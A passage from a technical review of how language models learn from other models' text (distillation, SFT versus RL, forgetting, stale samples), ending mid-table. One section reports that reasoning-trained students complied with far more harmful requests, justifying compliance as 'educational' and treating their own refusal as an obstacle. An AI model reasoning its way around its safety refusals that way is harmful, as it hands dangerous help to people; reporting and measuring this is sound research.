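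Luo and colleagues blame the drop in accuracy on accumulating errors. To test this, they wrote 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which need no mathematical insight. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's answers had grown from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy had dropped by 30%. In imitation theory's terms, the student had picked up the teacher's answer length *T* before reaching the teacher's low error rate ε.

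That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate length. A model that has made a mistake in its reasoning will also write more, so the errors could be causing the long answers. Long answers can also occur with high accuracy. After 32,000 examples, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 4,000 tokens per answer and scored 66%. Forcing the same trained model to give shorter or longer answers would test the explanation more directly.

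### Shorter text for smaller students

If long reasoning is the difficulty, a small student should do better with shorter examples. Ren and colleagues made a second training set with the same problems and clean solutions but no chain of thought. The 1.7B student did slightly better with this short version, scoring 59.5% on MATH500 compared with 56.2% with the long one. The larger students did far better with the long version. On AIME24, the 4B student scored 19 points higher with the chain of thought than without it, the 8B student 34 points higher and the 14B student 49 points higher. Training without it raised even the 14B student's score only from 14.7% to 17.0%, so nearly all the effect of size on this benchmark depended on the long reasoning.

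Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar crossover, the small model learnability gap mentioned earlier. They trained ten chat-trained students on answers to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. They compared long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, and answers by a 72B teacher with answers by a 3B teacher. A positive number in the table means the student did better with the long reasoning or the larger teacher.

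| Student | Long minus short reasoning | 72B minus 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

The smaller entries could easily be noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each student answered them once, so one more correct answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The trend across ten students is more convincing than any one row, but the training method also changed with student size. Training updated all the weights in students under 14B but only LoRA adapters in the 32B and 70B students, at ten times the learning rate.

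Training also lasted only two passes. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that with longer training, the medium-sized students might have benefited more from long reasoning than from short. Li and colleagues' 3B cutoff is therefore probably specific to their recipe. Small students can also benefit from some long reasoning. A 3B student scored 45.9 when trained on one long example for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 on short examples only and 40.3 on long ones only.

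The teacher matters for the effect of size too. Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's answers with DeepSeek-R1's for the same set of problems and retrained two of the students:

| Gain in percentage points | 8B student | 14B student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Qwen3-32B as teacher | 35.7 | 51.3 | 15.6 |
| AIME24, DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | 28.0 | 44.6 | 16.6 |
| Programming, Qwen3-32B as teacher | 1.9 | 17.6 | 15.7 |
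| Programming, DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | 13.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 |

With another teacher's text, the larger student's advantage in competition mathematics barely changed, but its advantage in programming shrank by more than half. The 8B model could carry reasoning from mathematics over to code quite well with that text, although the results from Qwen3-32B's answers alone would have suggested that it couldn't.

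Training on human-written solutions to the same problems gave worse results than training on either teacher's text. It lowered the 14B student's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4% and the 8B student's from 29.1% to 7.9%. Their MATH500 scores fell by 3.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. The larger student lost somewhat less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to the quality of the solutions, which were short and often skipped steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about learning from people in general.

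### Parameters or prior knowledge

Ren and colleagues' best evidence for separating the effect of size from that of prior knowledge comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. They trained students on 20,000 long Countdown solutions written by Qwen3-32B. These solutions contain a lot of trial and error and checking, but almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic.

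Among the Qwen3 students, larger models gained more from practice at the game. The 14B student's AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, the 8B student's from 12.0% to 26.0%, and the 4B student's from 11.0% to 21.0%, while the 1.7B student's fell from 5.7% to 5.3%. But InternLM2.5-20B, the largest student in this test, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%, a much smaller gain than the 4B Qwen3 student made from the same solutions.

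InternLM could learn from a teacher when the text contained mathematics, as the main training set raised its MATH500 score from 53.7% to 80.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that a student learns how to search and check from Countdown, but benefits only if it already knows enough mathematics to apply those skills. This explanation fits the results, although the Qwen3 models might also have seen similar reasoning in pretraining. It is also consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller learnability gap than a general model of the same size.

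Parameter count is also a poor guide to improvement across model families. With the main training set, Granite 4.1 8B gained 36 points in programming and Gemma 3 27B gained 17, though both started below 8%.

### What else came with the reasoning

The students also became less safe. Ren and colleagues tested three of them on 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. Before training, Qwen3-14B complied fully with 20.0% of the requests. This rose to 53.7% after training on the long mathematics answers, but only to 23.3% after training on the same answers without the chain of thought. The chain of thought must therefore account for most of the increase.

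The trained model's replies often included a justification for complying. They would begin with a warning, state that the information was for educational purposes, and then supply it. A phrase search found such justifications in 67.3% of replies after training with chains of thought, 31.0% after training without chains of thought, and 6.3% before any training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that its own refusal had become one of them. The phrase counts support this only indirectly.

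This is generalization from borrowed text in a fairly strong sense, since nothing in the training set concerned harmful requests. It is unclear whether the effect grows with student size, because the safety tests covered only Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and InternLM2.5-20B and did not include the students that learned least from the reasoning.

### Predicting what people choose

All the successful teachers so far were other models. The closest equivalent for human behavior is *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), which fine-tuned 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This dataset, built for *Centaur* (2024), a 70B model of human cognition, contains text records of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The models learned to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions,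 what the participant had seen, and the earlier choices and outcomes.

Oh and Gobet scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, measured in nats. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and 0.51 to about 60%.

Model size hardly affected scores for new participants in experiments that were in the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare fairly, five from Qwen3 and three from Llama 3, all scored between 0.509 and 0.537. Adding trainable LoRA parameters made up for a smaller model. A 0.6B model with many of them scored 0.513, about the same as a 14B model with few (0.516). Human choices are partly random, so no model can predict them perfectly, and these models may have been close to the limit. On 18 experiments absent from the training data, the same eight models scored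 between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest in each family was clearly the best.

It is easy to read this as evidence that larger models generalize more from human behavior. But the larger models were already better at the new experiments before they had trained on any of these choices:

| Advantage of a model ten times larger, in nats | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
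| Llama 3, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Training on human choices slightly reduced the larger models' lead on new experiments. Their scores improved no more than the smaller models' scores did, and perhaps a little less. The differences are small, and the Llama results come from only three models, so this is weak evidence that larger models learn less from the data. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that larger models generalize more from human behavior.

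Differences in how the researchers tested the models may explain the contrast with the mathematics results. Oh and Gobet's models predicted one choice at a time and saw the participant's actual choices so far before each prediction, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. Ren and colleagues' students had to continue from their own text for thousands of tokens, where a small difference in error rate can decide whether they reach the answer. If so, a large model's advantage would come more from applying what it learned reliably over a long output than from learning more from the demonstrations. Having the human-choice models play through whole experiments on their own would help test this explanation.

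### The missing own-data runs

None of these studies included a control in which students of different sizes trained on their own correct answers. Ren and colleagues came closest. They compared SFT on the 32B teacher's answers with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B's own attempts at the same problems, using the same batch size, answer limit and number of updates. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME24 score from 14.7% to 19.7%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. Programming scores were 44.0% after reinforcement learning and 55.1% after SFT. Results for instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

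On AIME24, *D* is therefore 5.0 − 51.3, or −46.3 points, a large advantage for the other model's text. But SFT and RL differ in more than who wrote the training text, and here the SFT student also had a more capable teacher. Ren and colleagues did not match total computation, and they caution that a different reward or algorithm could change the result. Without the same pair of runs at 1.7B, we can't tell from this figure how *D* changes with size.

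Li and colleagues' experiments happen to include a rough comparison at two sizes. Qwen2.5-3B was both a student and the small teacher, and Qwen2.5-32B was both a student and the model that generated the short solutions. Each therefore trained once on answers from its own original version. Strictly, these answers become stale after the first update because the student has changed, but no other model generated them.

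| Average score after training on | 3B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 39.4 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary answers by Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Long reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.3 | 73.0 |

With the 72B model's ordinary answers, *D* was −0.3 for the small student and −0.2 for the large one, so neither gained noticeably from text written by another model. With the reasoning model's text, *D* was −0.9 for the small student and −13.7 for the large one. Size seems to have mattered only when the borrowed text showed a way of working the students did not already use.

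This is the most direct evidence in these studies that larger models are better at learning from others in particular, but it is thin. It rests on two students, trained by different methods, with one run each. With the 72B teacher's answers, the 3B student did 7.5 points better on one competition benchmark and about 3 points worse on each of two others, so its near-zero overall gap reflects larger differences that cancel out. For a small model, mixing its own text with borrowed text may also be more useful than choosing between them. When Li and colleagues gave the 3B student four parts of its own answers to one part of the 72B model's, it scored 45.8, about six points more than with either alone.

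## Same student, its own outputs or someone else's

Other experiments keep the student the same and vary who wrote its training text. Students often keep more of their existing skills when they train on their own text. But how closely the text resembles what the student would have written seems to matter more than who wrote it. The few experiments with students of several sizes give conflicting results on the effect of size.

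### Changing the rules after training

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it on each with a changed rule. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the rule. In a street navigation task, the model was trained to choose compass directions and tested on relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had versions with and without images.

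| Score under the new rule, in percent | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% more likely happened because the model kept answering with compass directions, which would all count as wrong, than because it lost spatial skill.

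The two methods differed in more than who wrote the text. During RL, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts and the program's feedback in the prompt. RL also relied on an initial round of SFT to make the model follow the required format. Ren and colleagues replied that SFT can generalize if it lasts long enough, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can match RL given enough data from a suitable source. Chu and colleagues trained only one size of model, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have handled the new rules better.

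### What the student forgets

Even when SFT and RL teach a new task equally well, SFT tends to make the student forget more of what it already knew. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of training settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. As scores on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated benchmarks barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop.

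The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's output probabilities on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions *P* and *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

They studied it most closely in a toy task where a small network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any even digit for an even image, or any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the untrained network gives 60% to "4", 5% to each other even digit and 4% to each odd digit. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the rest. With the trained network as *P* and the original as *Q*, the divergence is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the SFT labels are "0" for every even image, the network has to move all its probability to "0", and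 the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0. RL tends towards the first solution because it reinforces correct answers the network already gives, while SFT trains the network to match whatever labels it is given.

A curve fitted to the KL divergence (with *P* and *Q* the other way round) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's probabilities. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So a student can learn from a fixed set of labels without forgetting much, if the labels are close enough to its own behavior.

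A student can still lose old skills when it trains on its own text. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models that trained only on answers from their starting version forgot severely. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting, and so did SFT on answers saved from an RL run.

Piskorz and colleagues got a different result in a controlled comparison that varied the loss as well as the author of the answers. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL penalizes it for giving too much to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links SFT to forward KL and RL to reverse KL.

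With 8B teachers and 1B students, the best average accuracy on three reasoning tasks was 73% after training on the teacher's text and 72% after training on the student's own. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of who wrote the text, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. When learning rates were varied on one task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

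This conflicts with *RL's Razor*, possibly because Piskorz and colleagues' students saw the teacher's full probabilities for every token, whereas students in ordinary SFT see only the token the text's author chose. A badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried so many settings.

The student's own text did help with harder problems. Students trained on their own answers to a three-number arithmetic game scored 10 to 15 points higher on the four-number version than students trained on the teacher's answers. This advantage did not reliably last through a later round of RL. Most answers in these experiments were short, averaging 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to build up. In a test with 622-token answers, the student's own text combined with reverse KL gave the best result, but each condition was run only once.

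The main comparison in *RL's Razor* can't show how forgetting changes with model size, because it used only one language model and the 7B robot model learned a different kind of task.

### When the student writes and a teacher grades

On-policy distillation has become popular mainly because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines cite figures from the Qwen3 team, who started with a student already trained on a teacher's answers that scored 55.0% on AIME24. From that starting point, RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

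In their own version, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. They estimate that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%, assuming the earlier trend continued. They also estimate that on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation than SFT would have.

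The method can also restore lost skills. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on unrelated chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%. Chat replies in the mixture preserved the model's skills better when they came from Qwen3-8B itself than when they came from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

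Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that how broadly a student improves depends on whether its teacher comes from the same base model (a related teacher) or a different one (an unrelated teacher). They trained 1.5B and 7B students on English mathematics problems with both kinds of teacher. Students with related teachers came close to the teacher's level on Chinese problems, long chains of problems and programming. Students with unrelated teachers improved mainly on the kind of problem they had practiced. The 7B student's unrelated teacher was clearly better at mathematics than its related teacher, but it produced a much weaker student.

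The students seem to have learned a way of reasoning more than particular answers, because problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved. The next-token probabilities support this. The overlap between the student's 16 most likely tokens and the teacher's grew during training when the teacher was related to the student, but stayed flat or shrank when it was unrelated. The broad influence could also do harm, since a teacher worse at science than its student lowered the student's science score even when all the training prompts were about mathematics.

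The pattern was the same at 1.5B and 7B, so there is no sign that student size mattered here. But in the main comparisons, the unrelated teacher was also the larger one (7B against 1.5B for the small student, and 14B against 7B for the large one). Bao and colleagues' 0.5B student also did worse with a much larger teacher, although that teacher came from its own family. Some of the apparent effect of ancestry may therefore come from the difference in size.

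### Reasoning in another model's style

The pirate experiment described earlier was part of a larger 2026 study of off-model SFT. The researchers trained students on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, mostly with LoRA, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores for following instructions and for general knowledge, but some did much worse on mathematics, especially on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

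The researchers considered four explanations:

- **The student imitates a weaker teacher.** Qwen students also got worse after training on replies by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than they were. A line fitted to all the pairs still predicted a substantial loss when student and teacher were equally good. Weaker teachers did more harm on average, but most of that pattern came from the Llama models.
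- **The text is too improbable for the student.** How improbable the replies were only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even less probable, yet did much less harm.
- **Training adds noise to the model's parameters.** The researchers mixed two kinds of example, each marked with its own tag, so that the student would learn the teacher's manner under only one tag. It later did worse under that tag and kept its ability under the other, which general noise would not explain.
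- **The student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using.** The researchers favor this explanation. Qwen models usually lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, for example, and they stopped doing so after training on replies by Llama-3.1-8B.

The best evidence for the last explanation is that the damage is easy to undo. A small number of chat replies that the student had written before the training usually restored most of its mathematical ability, even though those replies were unrelated to the benchmarks. Starting the student's answer with a few words from its original version also helped. Qwen3 models trained on a teacher's replies with their separate reasoning mode switched off lost less performance once it was switched back on, presumably because the training had not changed that reasoning.

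Recovery was sometimes incomplete. Giving one damaged student up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed its gap with the original but did not close it. After training that changed all the weights, Qwen students recovered fully, but Llama-3.3-70B stayed somewhat impaired.

The pirate answers did almost no harm, so an unfamiliar way of speaking seems harmless as long as the student can carry out the reasoning steps.

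The students ranged from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B and included two Llama models and DeepSeek-V3.1. There was no trend with size, and the loss varied widely from pair to pair. In one test, the researchers put examples of the teacher's replies in the prompt during training and removed them afterwards, so that the student would link the style to the prompt. This protected Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 fairly well, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B less well. The nominal sizes are also misleading, because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model.

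### Choosing text that fits

If distance causes the trouble, a developer can look for other authors' text that lies close to the student. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) takes this approach by leaving SFT as it is and making the data more on-policy. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, use a simpler method called GRAPE. They collect several models' correct answers to each question, compute how probable each answer is under the student, and train on the most probable ones. They compared these with answers taken only from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the models:

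| Average score on coding and mathematics | Answers from the 405B model | Answers that fit the student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 56.7 |

Within the Llama family, the smaller student benefited about twice as much from a good fit as the larger one, as we would expect if larger models handle unfamiliar text better. But the Qwen student benefited far more than either Llama student, so differences between families are much larger than any effect of size.

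The closest text was not always the best. Zhang, Dai and Peng also fine-tuned a copy of each student, had the copy write solutions, and trained the original student on those. This worked less well than the standard dataset, by 5.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, which they suggest is because the solutions had become too similar to one another. Both students therefore did better with text by others than with text by their own trained copies, and the gap was somewhat wider for the larger one. This is only a hint, because there was one run of each and all students used the same learning rate.

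### A 9B student and a 3B author

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly swap a model's own outputs for those of a model of a different size. Its students were EuroLLM-9B and a 3B model from the Aya family. Each wrote 64 answers to every prompt, in seven languages, and a separate reward model scored them. The researchers then trained each student on its own answers, using either SFT on the best answer or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the best answer to a clearly worse one. They later repeated the 9B student's training with the 3B model's answers. They also tried SFT on an existing instruction dataset that they had translated.

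These are the changes in benchmark score, averaged here over the seven languages for students that trained on all of them together:

| Method and training text | 3B student | 9B student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the instruction dataset | −7.5 | −6.3 |
| SFT on the student's own best answers | −7.4 | 0.0 |
| SFT on the 3B model's best answers | (own text) | −6.8 |
| DPO on the student's own answers | +0.1 | +0.4 |
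| DPO on the 3B model's answers | (own text) | +0.2 |

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that preference training needs the student's own text and that the source of the text matters more than its quality. Their results only partly support this. Under DPO, the 9B student gained 0.4 points from its own answers and 0.2 from the 3B model's, a very small difference. Under SFT the difference was large, but the 3B model's best answers harmed the 3B model about as much as the 9B one, so the text was probably just poor training material. SFT's learning rate was also 40 times DPO's, which may have made the damage worse.

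The first two rows allow a rare comparison of the self-other gap at two sizes, because both students trained on the same outside text by the same method. *D* was 0.1 points for the 3B student and 6.3 for the 9B student. When they trained on one language at a time, *D* was −1.2 for the 3B student and 2.2 for the 9B student. In both cases *D* was higher for the larger student, contrary to the idea that larger models are especially good at learning from others.

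One reason for caution is that the two students come from different families. A more general reason is that larger models tend to write better text, so their own data improve with size while the outside data stay the same. The gap between learning from their own outputs and learning from others' can then widen even if larger models also get better at learning from others.

### Larger students, online and offline

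An older experiment tested the effect of student size directly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to give responses that people prefer. They began with datasets of paired responses, and an 11B judge marked the better one in each pair. In offline training, the student learned directly from these pairs. In online training, a 770M preference model learned from the same pairs and then chose between new responses that the student wrote. Both used the same loss, so the main differences were the source of the responses and the model that graded them.

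With 770M students, online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Tang and colleagues also tried better offline text, replacing the original pairs with responses by a student that had finished online training, but offline students improved only slightly on their starting point. Pairs with at least one response by the starting model worked better, which again suggests that closeness to that model matters.

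Offline students learned to tell the better response in a pair from the worse one with 60 to 70% accuracy, while online students did no better than chance on the same pairs. Yet the online students wrote better responses. Offline training had lowered the probability of both the better and the worse responses in the pairs, but it lowered the worse ones more, so the students learned to rank the pairs without becoming more likely to write the better responses.

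To see whether size would help, Tang and colleagues divided each offline score by the best online score for a student of the same size. This ratio rose slowly as students got larger, but a gap remained at 11B, and the researchers could not tell whether it would eventually close. The result is weak support for the idea that larger models learn relatively more from others' text.

Even that small change may partly reflect how the experiment was set up. The preference model stayed at 770M while the students grew, and its mistakes limited how much the online students could gain. Tang and colleagues expect that a larger preference model would have widened the gap. They also used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger students to save computation. Every student had first trained on all the responses in the datasets, so the offline text was closer to what it would write itself than another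 author's text would normally be.

Size helped more when the offline students trained on shuffled responses saved from an online run. At 770M, these responses were little better than ordinary offline data on most of the datasets. At 11B, training on them came much closer to online training on two of the three tasks Tang and colleagues tested at that size. Larger students seem to have learned better from responses generated at a different stage of training, even though they made only slow progress with the original pairs.

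## A model's own older samples

Stale samples are off-policy only because an earlier version of the same model wrote them. If larger models learn better from text they did not write, they might also learn better from their own older samples. Tang and colleagues' 11B students learned well from responses saved from an online run, which hinted at this. One direct test of model size also supports it, but later experiments on mathematics mostly do not, and in those the loss function matters much more than model size.

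### Why developers train on stale samples

In RL for language models, generating the answers usually takes longer than learning from them. *DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that generation takes 50 to 80% of each training step. The longest 1% of answers are also more than ten times as long as the median. A synchronous system waits for every answer before it updates the model, so most of the hardware sits idle while the last few finish. Training agents makes this worse. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mentions software tasks on which a single attempt can take more than 100 minutes.

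In an asynchronous system, some processors generate answers while others train the model, so the model has been updated several times by the time it trains on an answer. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8B chatbot about 40% faster this way, and in GPT-4 evaluations it did as well as one trained synchronously.

Even training that researchers call on-policy often uses slightly old samples. A common recipe is to generate one large batch, split it into four parts, and update the model on each in turn, so the last part comes from a version of the model that is three updates old.

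### Importance ratios and clipping

RL methods correct for the age of a sample by comparing how probable each token is now with how probable it was when the model wrote it. This is the importance ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{token's probability under the current model}}{\text{token's probability under the version that wrote it}}$$

If the old version gave a token a 20% probability and the current model gives it 30%, the ratio is 1.5. The current model would write that token 1.5 times as often as it appears in the old samples, so the token gets 1.5 times the weight.

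An exact correction for a whole answer would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can become very large. For example, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Most methods therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, note that this avoids the huge weights but generally biases the update.

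Most methods also limit how far one batch can move a token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), maximize this quantity for each token:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. *A* is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others each get −0.58.

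| Token's probability, then → now | Ratio | Token in the correct answer | Token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 22% | 1.1 | Training raises it further | Training lowers it |
| 20% → 30% | 1.5 | No further effect | Training lowers it |
| 20% → 10% | 0.5 | Training raises it | No further effect |

Clipping stops an update once the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the intended direction. With fresh samples it has no effect, because every ratio is 1. As samples get older, more ratios fall outside the range and more of the learning signal is lost. *BAPO* (2025) reports this pattern for GRPO at several levels of staleness, along with less stable training and a faster loss of variety in the model's answers.

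### Larger summarizers tolerated older samples

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether tolerance for stale samples grows with model size. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. Each model wrote enough summaries for *N* updates, trained on them, and then wrote more. *N* ranged from 1 to 64, and every run had 256 updates in total, so at *N* = 64 the model wrote summaries only four times. A reward model with 410 million parameters scored the summaries during training. Afterwards, a separate 6.7B model judged how often they beat summaries written by people. The researchers also tracked how far each model drifted from its starting point, since a model can often raise its win rate by drifting further.

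With PPO, older samples lowered the win rate, though *N* = 2 was nearly as good as *N* = 1. Runs on older samples followed the same trade-off between win rate and drift as runs on fresh ones, but moved along it more slowly. This slower progress explains at least some of the drop in win rate.

The effect of stale samples depended heavily on the loss. PPO was the best method with fresh samples, but online DPO, which trains the model on ranked pairs of its own summaries, tolerated stale ones far better. It was the only method that still learned reasonably well at *N* = 64. Plain SFT on the better of two summaries did poorly with stale samples, so online DPO's advantage may come from comparing the summaries in each pair.

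The researchers then used online DPO to train models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model ended far from its best result at *N* = 16 and *N* = 32, while the largest stayed close to its best even at *N* = 64. A larger reward model did not produce this improvement when the summarizer stayed at 410 million parameters, so tolerance for older samples depended on the size of the model being trained.

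This is the clearest evidence that larger models learn better from their own older samples, but it comes from one task and three small models. The researchers also judged tolerance of older samples by how tightly the results clustered on a plot. If older samples mainly slow training, a large model might lose less in 256 updates simply because it starts out writing better summaries and has less left to learn.

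### A stability limit that did not move

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked at how much staleness a model can take before training fails altogether. They used plain GRPO to train Llama-3.2 chat models with 1B and 3B parameters on mathematics problems. The copy of the model that wrote the answers received the latest parameters every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The researchers crossed these intervals with four learning rates and recorded when the reward suddenly dropped:

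| Updates between synchronizations | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 320 |

The table is the same for both models. Runs were stable when the synchronization interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This makes sense because the product roughly measures how much the model can change before the copy that generates its samples is updated to match it.

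Unstable runs collapsed when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of the interval.

Suppose a developer synchronizes every 16 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The product of the interval and the learning rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so training is stable. Synchronizing every 32 updates saves time but doubles the product to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and training collapses after 320 updates. Halving the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸ returns the product to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues ran the 3B model at this setting for about 1,400 updates without a collapse.

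Lowering the learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it, so a run may look stable at first. With 32 updates between synchronizations, halving the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ moves the collapse from update 32 to update 64. The product of the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronizations is still five times the level at which runs collapse.

Qwen3-8B lasted twice as long, with a budget of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ before it collapsed. Its size may explain this, but the model also came from another family and trained on other problems. It did not visibly tolerate more staleness, since it collapsed at the same three learning rates as the Llama models did with the same interval of 16 updates.

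The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of model size. Neighboring settings differ by a factor of two or more, so the table would look the same even if the 1B model's limit were little more than half the 3B model's. The collapse times are more precise and agree to within roughly 10%, but the two models differ in size by only a factor of three.

The limit is specific to this setup. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 1B model trained with a different loss, averaging 19 updates per set of samples at a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these two numbers gives about 90 times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. The run still produced a checkpoint good enough to continue training from, although the developers then cut the number of updates to nine to improve stability.

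### What staleness costs at each size

Three other studies trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on mathematics with GRPO, using both fresh and stale samples. Zheng and colleagues stored each sample for 256 updates before using it. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, had the model write enough answers for 1,024 updates at a time. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, used samples that were 16 updates old. The table gives the resulting loss in average accuracy, in percentage points:

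| Study | Age of stale samples, in updates | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
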